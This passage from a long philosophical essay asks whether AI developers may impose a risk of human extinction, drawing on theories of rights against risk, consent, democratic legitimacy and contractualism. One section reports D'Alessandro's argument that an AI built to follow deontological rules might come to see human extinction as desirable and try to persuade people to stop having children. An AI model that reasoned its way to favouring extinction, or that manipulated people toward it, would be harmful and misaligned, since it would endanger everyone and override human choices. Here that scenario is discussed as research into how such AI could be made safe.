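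But Broome also says it is wrong to take advantage of ignorance that further research could remove. Whether a finished AI would kill everyone may depend on facts about its design that researchers could discover with more time. If so, a company that launches before they finish is like a government that approves a project today because it will learn tomorrow who the victims would be. This is an objection to launching early, and it would no longer apply once researchers could learn nothing more.

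After the tunnel opens, the drivers who save time could also compensate the victims' families. With the AI, those who gain can never pay for the deaths, because the gains and the deaths occur in different outcomes. If the AI causes extinction, there are no winners to pay and no families to receive the money, and if it succeeds, there are no deaths to compensate.

### Choosing without a ranking

If neither option is better, the incommensurability view gives no reason to refuse the gamble. Whether either choice is justified depends on the rule for choosing. Under the rule the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls optimization, a choice is justified only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Neither the gamble nor safety meets that standard, so a company couldn't justify a launch and a government couldn't justify a ban. Under the economist Amartya Sen's rule of maximization, a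 choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. Both options meet that standard, so a company that takes a 10% risk with everyone's life has done nothing irrational.

Sen's rule also allows a series of choices that ends badly. Suppose the two functions above have cutoffs of 2% and 30%, and a government plans to allow AI with a 3% risk of extinction. It may choose safety instead, because the rule ranks neither option above the other. Some years later, for the same reason, it may give up safety for an AI with a 29% risk and the same benefits as the first. Each choice was permissible, but together they replaced a 3% risk with a 29% risk for no added benefit.

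Broome argues that in such cases earlier choices should bind later ones. When the government turned down the 3% risk for the sake of safety, it also turned down every option worse than that risk. It can still change its mind, but only by disowning its first decision. This rule keeps a government that stands by its decisions from ending up with a worse option, but it doesn't determine which decision the government should make first.

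Raz and Chang think a person torn between a career in law and one as a clarinetist can settle that first decision by an act of will, committing to one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that when the careers are on a par, the commitment can itself create a reason to stay with the chosen one. But the musician commits only herself, while a company that launches the AI commits eight billion people, many of whom might have chosen safety.

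## Rights against being exposed to a risk of death

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, so the stranger is unharmed, and he never finds out. Most people would still say the man wronged him. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points to several signs that the man infringed one of the stranger's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him for it.

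Suppose a man points a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger, after leaving a cheque large enough to improve the sleeper's prospects overall. He still had no right to pull the trigger. A company that takes a 1% risk of extinction to make everyone five times richer does much the same to eight billion people. If people have a right against risk as well as against harm, the company wrongs all of them when it launches the AI, even if nobody dies and everyone gets rich.

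Jones's planner cannot account for the wrong of exposing people to a risk of death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, expected utility theory gives an outcome the same value however likely it was and whatever else might have happened. Under this theory, a rich world reached by risking extinction is worth exactly as much as the same world reached safely.

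It is harder to say what the sleeper has lost. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that exposing people to a risk diminishes their autonomy, their control over their own lives. Someone who buries a landmine in a public meadow takes away a safe place to walk, even from people who never step on the mine. If they knew about the mine, they could at least walk somewhere else, but nobody can move out of the way of an AI that might kill everyone.

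In her essay *Imposing Risks*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes turning on her stove and, through a freak accident, causing her neighbour's death. She says she ought not to have caused the death, but it was permissible to turn on the stove. She also takes seriously the idea that an act's actual outcome can determine whether it was permissible. If it does, the man with the revolver can defend himself by pointing out that the chamber was empty, and nobody can know whether the AI company acted wrongly until the launch is over.

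Oberdiek rejects this approach. According to a review of his work in Jotwell, he judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and thinks we have a duty to take reasonable care to find out the relevant facts before acting. This view fits the revolver case better, since the man had no evidence that the chamber was empty. It also means that a developer who skips an obvious safety test may do wrong even if the AI turns out to be harmless.

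### A right that can be outweighed

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argues that we have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on us, however small, but that people may infringe this right for a good enough reason. He compares it to a property right. If I need a drug to save my life and you have plenty of it but are away, I may take some without asking, but I then owe you compensation because the drug was yours.

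Following Thomson, McCarthy thinks an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right is infringed. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad as a one-unit harm that is certain to happen. A Sunday drive imposes so little risk on people who live near the road that pleasure is enough to justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

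On this measure, a 1% risk of death for someone with 40 years left to live is like losing about five months for certain. Many people would give up five months for five times their income, and the very poor would gain most. McCarthy's right therefore doesn't clearly forbid the launch. He says that the good probably has to be much greater than the burden, and that some burdens are too great for any good to justify, but he relies on intuition to identify those burdens. He also thinks people should usually seek consent before imposing a risk, unless asking would be too onerous.

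The number of people at risk matters too. In one of McCarthy's examples, a man wants to get rid of a chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, and on average one of them will die. McCarthy thinks that if using the pond is wrong, using the river must be wrong as well. He suggests that the rights of the million people combine into a stronger constraint, though he admits nobody has a clear theory of how rights add up. With the AI, the rights of eight billion people would combine, but eight billion people would also benefit.

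If the launch infringes people's rights without sufficient reason, then under McCarthy's theory, others may use proportionate force to prevent it and governments may punish it. They could act before anyone died, and without showing that the launch's expected harms outweighed its expected benefits.

### Compensating the dead

Thomson thinks that people who infringe a right usually owe compensation, even if they had good reason to infringe it. McCarthy's dissertation, *Morality and Risk*, describes an important form of this duty for risks, which is to compensate people if and only if the risk actually harms them. Under this duty, a driver would owe medical bills to a pedestrian he hits but nothing to the thousands he passes safely.

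This arrangement fails for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The plain case even reverses the arrangement, since people get the money only if the AI does not harm them.

The company could instead pay everyone before the launch for bearing the risk. Multiplying the VSL by a 1% risk gave $100,000 for an American. Paying even a tenth of that to each of eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, many times what any company is worth. The company would also have to delay the launch long enough for people to enjoy the money.

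Being unable to compensate people doesn't prove that the launch is wrong. In McCarthy's example, I could presumably take the drug to save my life even if I were too poor to replace it. But everyday risks are tolerable partly because people can expect compensation if they are harmed, and they can't expect it for extinction. If people have a right against that risk, almost all of its protection has to come before the launch.

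### When every act carries some risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick admitted that risk poses serious problems for theories of natural rights. If a right against being killed rules out any chance of killing someone, it forbids driving and even crossing the street. Häggström thinks crossing the street carries a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and he recalls that a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

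Nozick suggested that driving and mining differ from a very low-risk game of Russian roulette because they are normal or important parts of people's lives and have value for society. Smith objects that being normal makes little difference. Making toast would be fine even if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and playing roulette on strangers would be wrong even if it were an old custom. Being normal would matter just as little for risky AI launches, which companies could make normal simply by continuing them.

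Another natural response is to say that only risks above some limit infringe a right. Any limit looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a 0.1% risk should be acceptable and a 0.2% risk not. A more serious difficulty comes from an example in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, 2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but never one who doesn't realise what he is doing, and you can't be sure whether either skier is doing it on purpose.

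Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each of two skiers independently has a 6% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%. Judging each shot separately would avoid this result, but a single bullet that would hit both skiers would still be over the limit, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

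### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's 2% leads to the same difficulty. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), he introduced the Faust parameter, the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept for humanity to learn the answers to all its greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". That figure was for a single risk taken in return for one enormous benefit. Häggström describes it as the risk Aaronson would accept for AI's help against other threats, which is closer to Aaronson's reasons for continuing with AI in general.

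Some readers took the 2% for an estimate of the actual danger. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never given one, but he then also estimated a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race about as likely, or even more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution" and did not propose 2% as an acceptable risk for each new model.

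If developers treated it as a limit for each release, the thirty-fifth release would bring the total risk of extinction above 50%, even though every release was within the limit. The table shows how far the total risk from a series of independent releases would fall under lower limits.

| Risk of each release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
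| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1.0% |

With a limit of 0.1% per release, the total risk passes 2% at the twenty-first release. To keep the total for 35 releases within 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

These totals assume that the risk from each release is independent of the others. Suppose instead that all the danger comes from one unknown fact, such as whether a common safety method works on AIs that are smarter than people. If it does, every release is safe, and if it doesn't, the first one kills everyone. The total risk stays at 2% however many releases follow. The actual total is probably between these two cases, because surviving one release is some evidence that the next is safe, but the next model will be more capable.

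### What a developer may release next

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to the skier problem by applying the limit to each person who might be wronged, rather than to the act as a whole. Each skier faces only a 6% risk of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both. Critics answer that the problem returns when several acts threaten the same person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Michael Huemer adds that this approach implies that it is better to expose many people to risks just below the limit, even if someone is then sure to be harmed, than to expose one person to a risk just above it.

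AI releases are a clear example of repeated threats to the same people. Everyone alive faces the risk from all 35, so each person has a 51% chance of being killed, far above any sensible limit. If a different company made each release, no company would have exposed anyone to more than a 2% risk. A limit on each person's risk would protect people here only if it covered the combined risk from all companies. A developer would then have to know what its competitors had released and were about to release.

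We could also judge a whole course of action instead of each act in it. A developer would approve its next release only if the total risk from its entire plan for AI stayed within 2%. This explains why 35 acceptable releases can make an unacceptable programme, but it leaves open whether risks that people have already survived still count. If a developer has used up its 2% and nobody has died, it might claim a fresh 2% because the earlier risks are over. It could do this every time, and the total would again climb without limit, so past risks have to count. This seems right for the revolver too. If a man has already fired at the same sleeper five times, the risk from those shots should count when we judge whether he may fire again.

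We could instead give each possible killing a large negative value and multiply it by its probability, as McCarthy does with burdens. This handles the skiers well, because shooting both has twice the expected wrong of shooting one and also saves twice as many people, so if one shot is justified, both are. A theory of this kind can even keep an absolute ban on killing an innocent person for certain, by capping the value of good consequences and making such a killing bad enough to outweigh that cap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing one innocent person counts as −1,000. Nobody may then kill an innocent person for certain, however many lives it would save, but imposing a risk of death of up to 10% on one is permissible if it saves enough people.

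The acceptable risk from AI depends on how the badness of killing grows with the number of people killed. If killing eight billion people is eight billion times as bad as killing one, it has a value of −8 trillion. Even if a successful AI achieved the maximum benefit of 100, the highest acceptable risk would then be about 1 in 80 billion. That limit would rule out any release with a risk worth worrying about, while still allowing Häggström to cross the street. But if the badness of killing also has a ceiling, so that killing everyone is hardly worse than killing one person, the developer could take a risk of nearly 10%. This second assumption is hard to accept, but anyone who rejects it needs to explain why benefits have a ceiling and wrongs do not.

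Deontologists disagree about whether to use expected utility. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends it, but thinks it needs substantial changes, partly to allow for the moral significance of sunk costs. Hansson and Tenenbaum doubt that any version of it can work. The harmless game of roulette gives one reason for doubt, because a theory based only on the chance of a death leaves out the wrong done to a sleeper who survives. A developer who followed such a theory would have to justify the risk beforehand, but would have nothing to answer for if the AI turned out to be safe.

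Smith keeps the limit but bases it on whether the harm would require something abnormal, rather than on how probable the harm is. For Smith, an act infringes a right when it could cause harm without anything abnormal happening, however improbable the harm is. If someone dies because you made toast, there must be a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. A death from Russian roulette needs no such explanation, even if you picked the gun at random from 100,000 revolvers and only one was loaded. We may cross the street because doing so could start a world war only through a long chain of unusual events.

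A developer who launched an AI without understanding how it works would resemble the roulette player, because nothing unusual would have to happen for it to go wrong. A developer who had built several reliable safeguards could say that extinction would require all of them to fail, which would be abnormal. This distinction is attractive, but it handles a long series of releases badly. If extinction would be abnormal for each of 35 releases, it would also be abnormal for the series, even with a total probability of 51%. Smith suggests that we could also limit the probability, which would fix this problem but bring back the question of how to add up the risks.

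The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can meet this test. Drivers put one another at risk, but if the roads are well run, each is better off than if none of them could drive.

The plain case does quite well on fairness, because everyone faces the same risk and gets the same proportional gain. But it wouldn't be to everyone's advantage. With Jones's figures and γ at 2, a person who already consumes more than about $460,000 a year gains too little from becoming five times richer to make up for a 1% risk of death. (Some of the people building AI are presumably in this group.)

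The larger difficulty is that drivers impose similar risks on each other, whereas almost nobody can expose an AI company to anything like the risk it imposes on them. The freedom to impose such a risk also couldn't be extended to everyone, as the freedom to drive can, because a few dozen companies each taking a 2% risk of human extinction would probably kill us all. If humanity accepted a total risk of 2% and divided it equally, each person could impose a risk of 2.5 in a trillion. That would be more than enough for everyday activities like crossing the street, but a company that wanted to take a 1% risk would need the shares of four billion people.

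## Consent to a risk that falls on everyone

People can give up a right against a risk by agreeing to take it. Häggström's taxi driver needs his passengers' agreement before he jumps the opening drawbridge, and asks for it. If they all said yes, he would still be reckless, but they could hardly complain that he had risked their lives. The crew of the ship waiting to pass could still complain, because he didn't ask them.

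If one passenger refuses, the driver can let her out and make the jump with the others. Nobody can opt out of the risk from an AI launch, so one person's refusal would either stop the launch for everyone or make no difference.

### What would count as agreeing

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong distinguishes three kinds of consent that people might give to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest comparison to releasing a superhuman AI, because both could affect almost everyone.

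The passengers would be giving explicit consent, because they know the risk and agree to it without being forced or tricked. In the plain case, the company would have to explain the 1% risk to eight billion people and get consent from each of them. Wong describes two difficulties for geoengineering that also apply here. Scientists can't tell people the odds if they don't know them, and it is unclear how anyone can voluntarily agree to something they can't avoid.

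Implied consent is consent inferred from people's behaviour. One argument is that people who already accept a technology have in effect accepted a new one that is about as dangerous. Another infers consent from what people buy or which jobs they take, much as economists use these choices to estimate a VSL. Townhall's opinion piece *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) argues similarly that the public is already steering AI through the free market, which it calls "a different form of democracy", even if people's actions often contradict their stated opinions.

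Buying an AI product is weak consent to the risk of extinction. A student who pays for a chatbot has not agreed to a 1% risk of extinction from a later model, and her neighbour who never uses AI faces the same risk. Customers can punish a company for a bad product only after it has failed, which would be too late if the failure caused extinction. Wong also doubts that the values people show in markets carry over to other decisions or stay the same over time. He adds that if experts can infer consent from those values, they end up deciding for everyone else.

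Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being fully rational. A surgeon relies on it when she operates on an unconscious man with a burst appendix. But she does so because she can't ask him, whereas a company could ask most of the people its AI might kill. Wong raises a more basic problem. Since nobody has actually agreed, the justification has to come from whatever makes the imagined conditions fair, and we could appeal to that directly without mentioning consent. (Contractualists build a whole moral theory on a related idea.)

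A community can also consent collectively, through elections or representatives, even if some members object. Wong discusses a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that a decision about geoengineering is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. For a gamble with everyone's life, those institutions would have to represent all eight billion people, including those whose own governments don't represent them.

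Wong thinks the choice between explicit and implied consent depends on a person's politics, so he doesn't endorse either. Explicit consent suits supporters of direct democracy, while implied consent suits people who trust markets. A company that cites its sales as evidence of consent and a protester who demands a referendum may therefore disagree about politics as much as about AI.

### The veto problem

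Medicine relies on explicit consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this gives a single patient with no expertise a veto over some treatments, even if many experts recommend them. A veto makes sense here because the treatment is for that patient, and other people usually lose little if she refuses.

Häggström, drawing on Hansson, argues that giving everyone a veto over large projects would in effect prohibit those that affect many people, and so end the technological progress that has created so much wealth. Without a veto, some people bear the risk unwillingly. Hansson thinks we shouldn't call that arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

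Even small projects would rarely get unanimous agreement. If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone agrees falls below one half once the group reaches 69 people. In a population of eight billion, we would expect eight refusals even if only one person in a billion objected, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000.

A veto also gives each person power over others. One person could keep a cure from everyone who needs it, including someone with six months to live, or demand an enormous payment for agreeing. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, and that others can override a refusal by those whose emissions contributed most to the climate crisis. This seems fair for a country that pollutes heavily and then blocks the remedy. AI companies can make little use of this argument,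 because most people who might refuse the plain case did nothing to cause the poverty or disease that AI would relieve.

The veto problem shows that building a bridge can be legitimate even if some people object. But a bridge usually adds very little risk, its owner can compensate anyone it injures, and people who dislike it can use another road. None of this is true of a 1% risk of extinction. So we can reject a universal veto without accepting that a majority vote is enough to justify that risk.

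### Whom a majority can speak for

Häggström concludes that informed consent is the wrong standard for engineering projects on this scale, but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He expects AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if it kills nobody, so people should be consulted about the hoped-for outcome as well as the risk. He thinks such consent would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it.

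Townhall objects that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It repeats a line often attributed to Henry Ford, that people would have asked him for faster horses. Voters may well be bad at predicting which inventions they will like, but a society that wrongly rejects a car can change its mind later. It may not be able to do so after wrongly accepting an AI. This supports voting only on the few technologies that might kill everyone.

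Suppose humanity voted on the plain case and 99% said yes. The other 80 million people would still face a 1% risk of death that they had refused, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Democracies already put unwilling people at risk, for example by raising speed limits or conscripting soldiers. But if people have a right not to be exposed to such risks, a vote doesn't obviously remove it, just as two passengers can't outvote the third on whether to jump the bridge.

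The strength of the minority's complaint also depends on what the majority wants. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of great harm without their consent when others get the benefit, and worse still when the benefit is a "pure benefit", which doesn't reduce anything bad. We may drive a little less carefully to get an injured stranger to hospital and spare him chronic pain, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson is mainly concerned with extreme suffering, but the distinction also applies to extinction risk. A majority that wants medicine and enough to eat has a better case for overruling the minority than one that wants larger houses.

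Other countries are harder to include. Americans are about 4% of the people at risk, and not all of them can vote in an American election. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. If a lottery chose its members, a farmer in Malawi would have the same chance of a seat as an engineer in San Francisco. That would make the decision much more representative, but people who were not picked would still not have consented to the risk.

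Representation matters in a decision to ban as well as in a decision to launch. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the study of existential risk for relying on the niche beliefs of a powerful and unrepresentative minority when the subject affects all of humanity. Their criticism is aimed at scholars, but it also applies to anyone who sets a limit on acceptable extinction risk for everyone else, whether that limit is 2% or zero.

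Children can't vote or give informed consent, so adults decide for them. Parents may accept a 1% risk of death for a child who needs heart surgery. If a parent accepted the same risk to a healthy child in return for five times the family's income, most people would call it abuse, even though the child would also be richer. For a child whose family can't afford medicine or clean water, the extra income is more like the surgery. A vote by adults may be enough to justify the risk for children who urgently need the benefits, but it seems a much weaker justification for those who are already healthy and well off.

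Wong observes that people not yet born cannot give explicit consent. In one respect this matters less for extinction than for geoengineering, which future generations would have to live with. If AI kills everyone at launch, those generations never exist, and if it succeeds, they are born into a rich world after the danger has passed, so nobody born later is exposed to the risk. This would change if the AI left humanity alive but permanently under its control, or if the danger lasted for decades, because people born in the meantime would face it without having had a say.

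### Having children without asking them

If it is always wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent, having children seems wrong too. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) traces this argument to the philosophers Shiffrin, Harrison and Singh. Every child will suffer some serious harms, and no child can agree to them in advance. People who never exist have no rights, so not having children wrongs nobody. If everyone followed the principle, humanity would die out within about a century, which is a problem for anyone who adopted it to protect humanity from AI.

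D'Alessandro describes a second argument, which doesn't involve consent. It starts from the common deontological view that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them.

1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Helping to cause pain is a way of harming, and helping to cause pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. It is wrong to harm someone unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
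4. The benefits of an ordinary life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

This doesn't assume that most lives are bad. If "dramatically greater" means ten times as great, even a life with three times as much pleasure as pain fails the test. The plain case passes because, with Jones's figures and γ at 2, an average American's expected gain in utility is about 13 times the expected loss. So a tenfold rule would forbid many ordinary parents from having a child but could allow a company to risk killing everyone.

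D'Alessandro wants to show that an AI built to follow deontological rules might not be safe, because it could come to see human extinction as desirable. Even if the AI refused to hurt anyone, it might try to persuade people to stop reproducing. D'Alessandro himself is not trying to stop people from having children, and he remarks that most people who learned that their moral theory allowed such risks would take this as evidence against that version of the theory.

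Someone who wants to require consent for AI can avoid the conclusion about children in several ways. They could reject the fourth step and insist that the good in most lives far outweighs the bad, but this only answers the second argument, because a large benefit doesn't amount to consent. They could also point out that the child would not otherwise exist, whereas the people an AI might kill already have lives to lose. But if a child born into constant agony has a complaint against the people who knowingly created it, that difference can't excuse every decision to have a child.

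A better reply is that we need consent only from people able to give it, and should act in the interests of everyone else. Doctors treat unconscious patients this way, and the same rule allows people to have children who can expect good lives. An AI company would still need consent from the adults it puts at risk, but it could decide for infants and future people based on their interests.

D'Alessandro also discusses Mogensen and MacAskill's "paralysis argument". Even a trip to the shops can slightly change when people conceive, and therefore who is born. You help to cause all the harms in those people's lives, so if causing harm is much worse than allowing it, you should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro accepts Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand. A shopping trip may change who is born without making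 any particular person more likely to suffer. But a launch gives everyone alive a 1% chance of being killed at once, so Unruh's reply doesn't excuse it.

### Who has been asked so far

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets out the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by November, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The organisers' polling found 64% agreement, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

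Public buy-in is a form of collective consent. The statement doesn't define how much is enough, or whether it has to come from outside the countries that build AI. At present, companies may go ahead unless a government stops them, so they treat the public's silence as permission. The statement would reverse that default by keeping a ban in place until the public supported lifting it. Scientists would also have to agree, so voters willing to accept a 1% risk couldn't lift the ban unless scientists thought that was safe.

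By late 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for restraint too. Thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reported that Robert O'Callahan, who had worked on AI chips at Google, resigned because he thought AI was progressing too fast. In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and urged the industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and called this a question "that society must answer".

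But a call to slow down is not a request for consent. OpenAI also wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. This may have made people safer, but the company chose to pause and could resume.

Amodei has gone further than most in admitting the problem. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November, Anderson Cooper told him "nobody has voted on this" and asked who had elected him and Sam Altman. According to Townhall, Amodei answered "no one" and said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies were making these decisions. In an earlier CBS interview, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he suggested some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments, but said it would take years.

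*Obsolete* counters that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such an AI at all. Anthropic once helped bring together about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Revising those principles did not give the participants a say in whether to take the risk of building such an AI.

People who want a slowdown are now taking their case to legislators. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by popular online video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Members of Congress have been seeking briefings on the danger, and in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress passed such a ban,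 Americans could vote out the members responsible, which they can't do to the head of an AI company, but the other 96% of humanity would still have had no vote.

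## Whether the risk can be justified to each person

No company could get consent from eight billion people, but it could ask how it would justify the launch to each of them individually. Contractualists think the launch is permissible only if none of those people could reasonably reject the principle behind it. According to T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who did most to develop the view, people may object because of what the principle would do to them, but not because another principle would produce more total welfare. Nobody actually has to agree, so one person can't veto a launch out of spite or greed.

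### Complaints that don't add up

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, recounts Scanlon's best-known example. A worker in a television transmitter room has had an accident and is getting agonising electric shocks. Saving him would mean interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If we add up their disappointment, it will outweigh his agony once enough people are watching. Scanlon instead compares the worker's complaint with each viewer's separately. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong, so the broadcast has to stop, however large the audience.

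The case against adding up different people's harms is that nobody experiences the total. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis on two people in a room who each have a toothache. We can say that the room contains twice the pain of one toothache, but each person feels only their own.

A hypothetical AI would make everyone five times richer except for one person, whom it would certainly kill. With Jones's figures and γ at 2, an average American would gain 0.8 units of utility a year, while the victim would lose all 6 units that a year of life provides. Jones's planner would accept the death because billions of small gains add up to more than the victim's loss. A contractualist would compare one person's gain of 0.8 with the victim's loss of 6 and refuse, even if the AI would enrich a trillion people.

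The answer could change if the riches would also save lives, because Scanlon thinks that when the strongest complaints on each side are equal, we should favor the side where more people have them.

### One million children and three vaccines

The AI in the plain case isn't certain to kill anyone, so contractualists have to decide how strong a person's complaint about a risk is. Ex ante contractualists judge this by the person's prospects beforehand, and ex post contractualists judge it by what actually happens to people.

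Johann Frick defends the ex ante version in "Contractualism and Social Risk". In the example that Rüger takes from him, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
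- The selective vaccine saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

If doctors choose the risky vaccine, about 1,000 children will die. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist would choose to leave a million children with a paralysed leg. Frick thinks this is a mistake. Suppose Ann is the only patient, and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 to her and a healthy life 10. The risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99, so a doctor who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same reasoning applies to every other child. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell each family that this was the best choice for their child on the evidence available. With the selective vaccine, the doctor couldn't say that to the families of the 1,000 identified children.

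A company could use the same argument in the plain case. In Jones's models everyone has the same income, so a gamble that is good for the average person is good for everyone. An ex ante contractualist refuses to add up different people's gains, but that makes no difference when nobody's interests conflict. With γ at 2, the contractualist would therefore accept the planner's 11.8% cutoff for fivefold consumption.

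### The victim nobody can name

Rüger objects that this approach lets ignorance decide whether someone may be killed. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of very thick glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the others, disfiguring 25 people and lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should save her.

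If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Firing at that box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and firing at the others gives 9.52. An ex ante contractualist must now let the person in the ordinary box die to spare the others a much smaller injury. With only 15 hostages, saving that person would have the higher expected value for each hostage. Rüger thinks this brings back the adding up of harms across people that contractualists set out to avoid, because the number of people affects the decision even though nobody's possible injury changes.

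The ex post version protects the hostage but seems to forbid ordinary activities such as driving. Someone will almost certainly die on the roads tomorrow, and that person's complaint is far stronger than any driver's complaint about having to stay at home. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, lists Fried and Elizabeth Ashford among the critics who find the ex post version too restrictive. Scanlon has moved away from it, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credits Frick's argument.

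Sophia Reibetanz tried to limit the ex post version to cases where somebody is certain to suffer harm. Steuwer replies with the example of a coin toss that will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Somebody will be harmed unless the coin lands on its edge, and it would be strange if that remote possibility made the toss acceptable.

Steuwer prefers to ask whether the facts already determine who the victim is. If they do, that person has a full complaint against being killed, even if nobody knows who they are. This test would protect the hostage in the opaque box but still allow a risk if chance has yet to determine who the victim will be.

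### When everyone shares the same fate

Steuwer also describes three ways to avert a disaster, each of which puts 40 million Californians at risk. A giant roulette wheel would kill exactly one of them. Separate guns, one aimed at each person, would each have a 1-in-40-million chance of firing. A gas would have a 1-in-40-million chance of killing them all. Each person faces the same risk in all three cases, and the average number of deaths is always one.

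An ex post contractualist looks at whoever turns out worst off. With the wheel, that person is certain to die. With the guns, there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies. With the gas, the worst-off person faces the same 1-in-40-million risk as everyone else, so the ex ante and ex post versions give the same answer.

The plain case is like the gas case. If the AI kills everyone, no survivor will have become rich at a victim's expense. Even if the AI's design already settles whether it will kill us, that would not single anyone out. The objection about unnamed victims therefore doesn't apply, and both versions allow the launch if it improves everyone's prospects.

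Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree about an AI that would certainly kill 1% of humanity, chosen at random, and make the rest five times richer. An ex ante contractualist would accept it. An ex post contractualist would forbid it but allow a 1% chance of killing everyone, which contradicts the common intuition that the chance of extinction is worse.

Comparing people's complaints one by one, and counting only the strongest, has an even stranger result. In Frick's example, a child with a paralysed leg loses a fifth of the value of a healthy life. A 19% risk of death is a slightly smaller expected loss, so on this view we should expose all of humanity to a 19% risk of extinction to save the child's leg.

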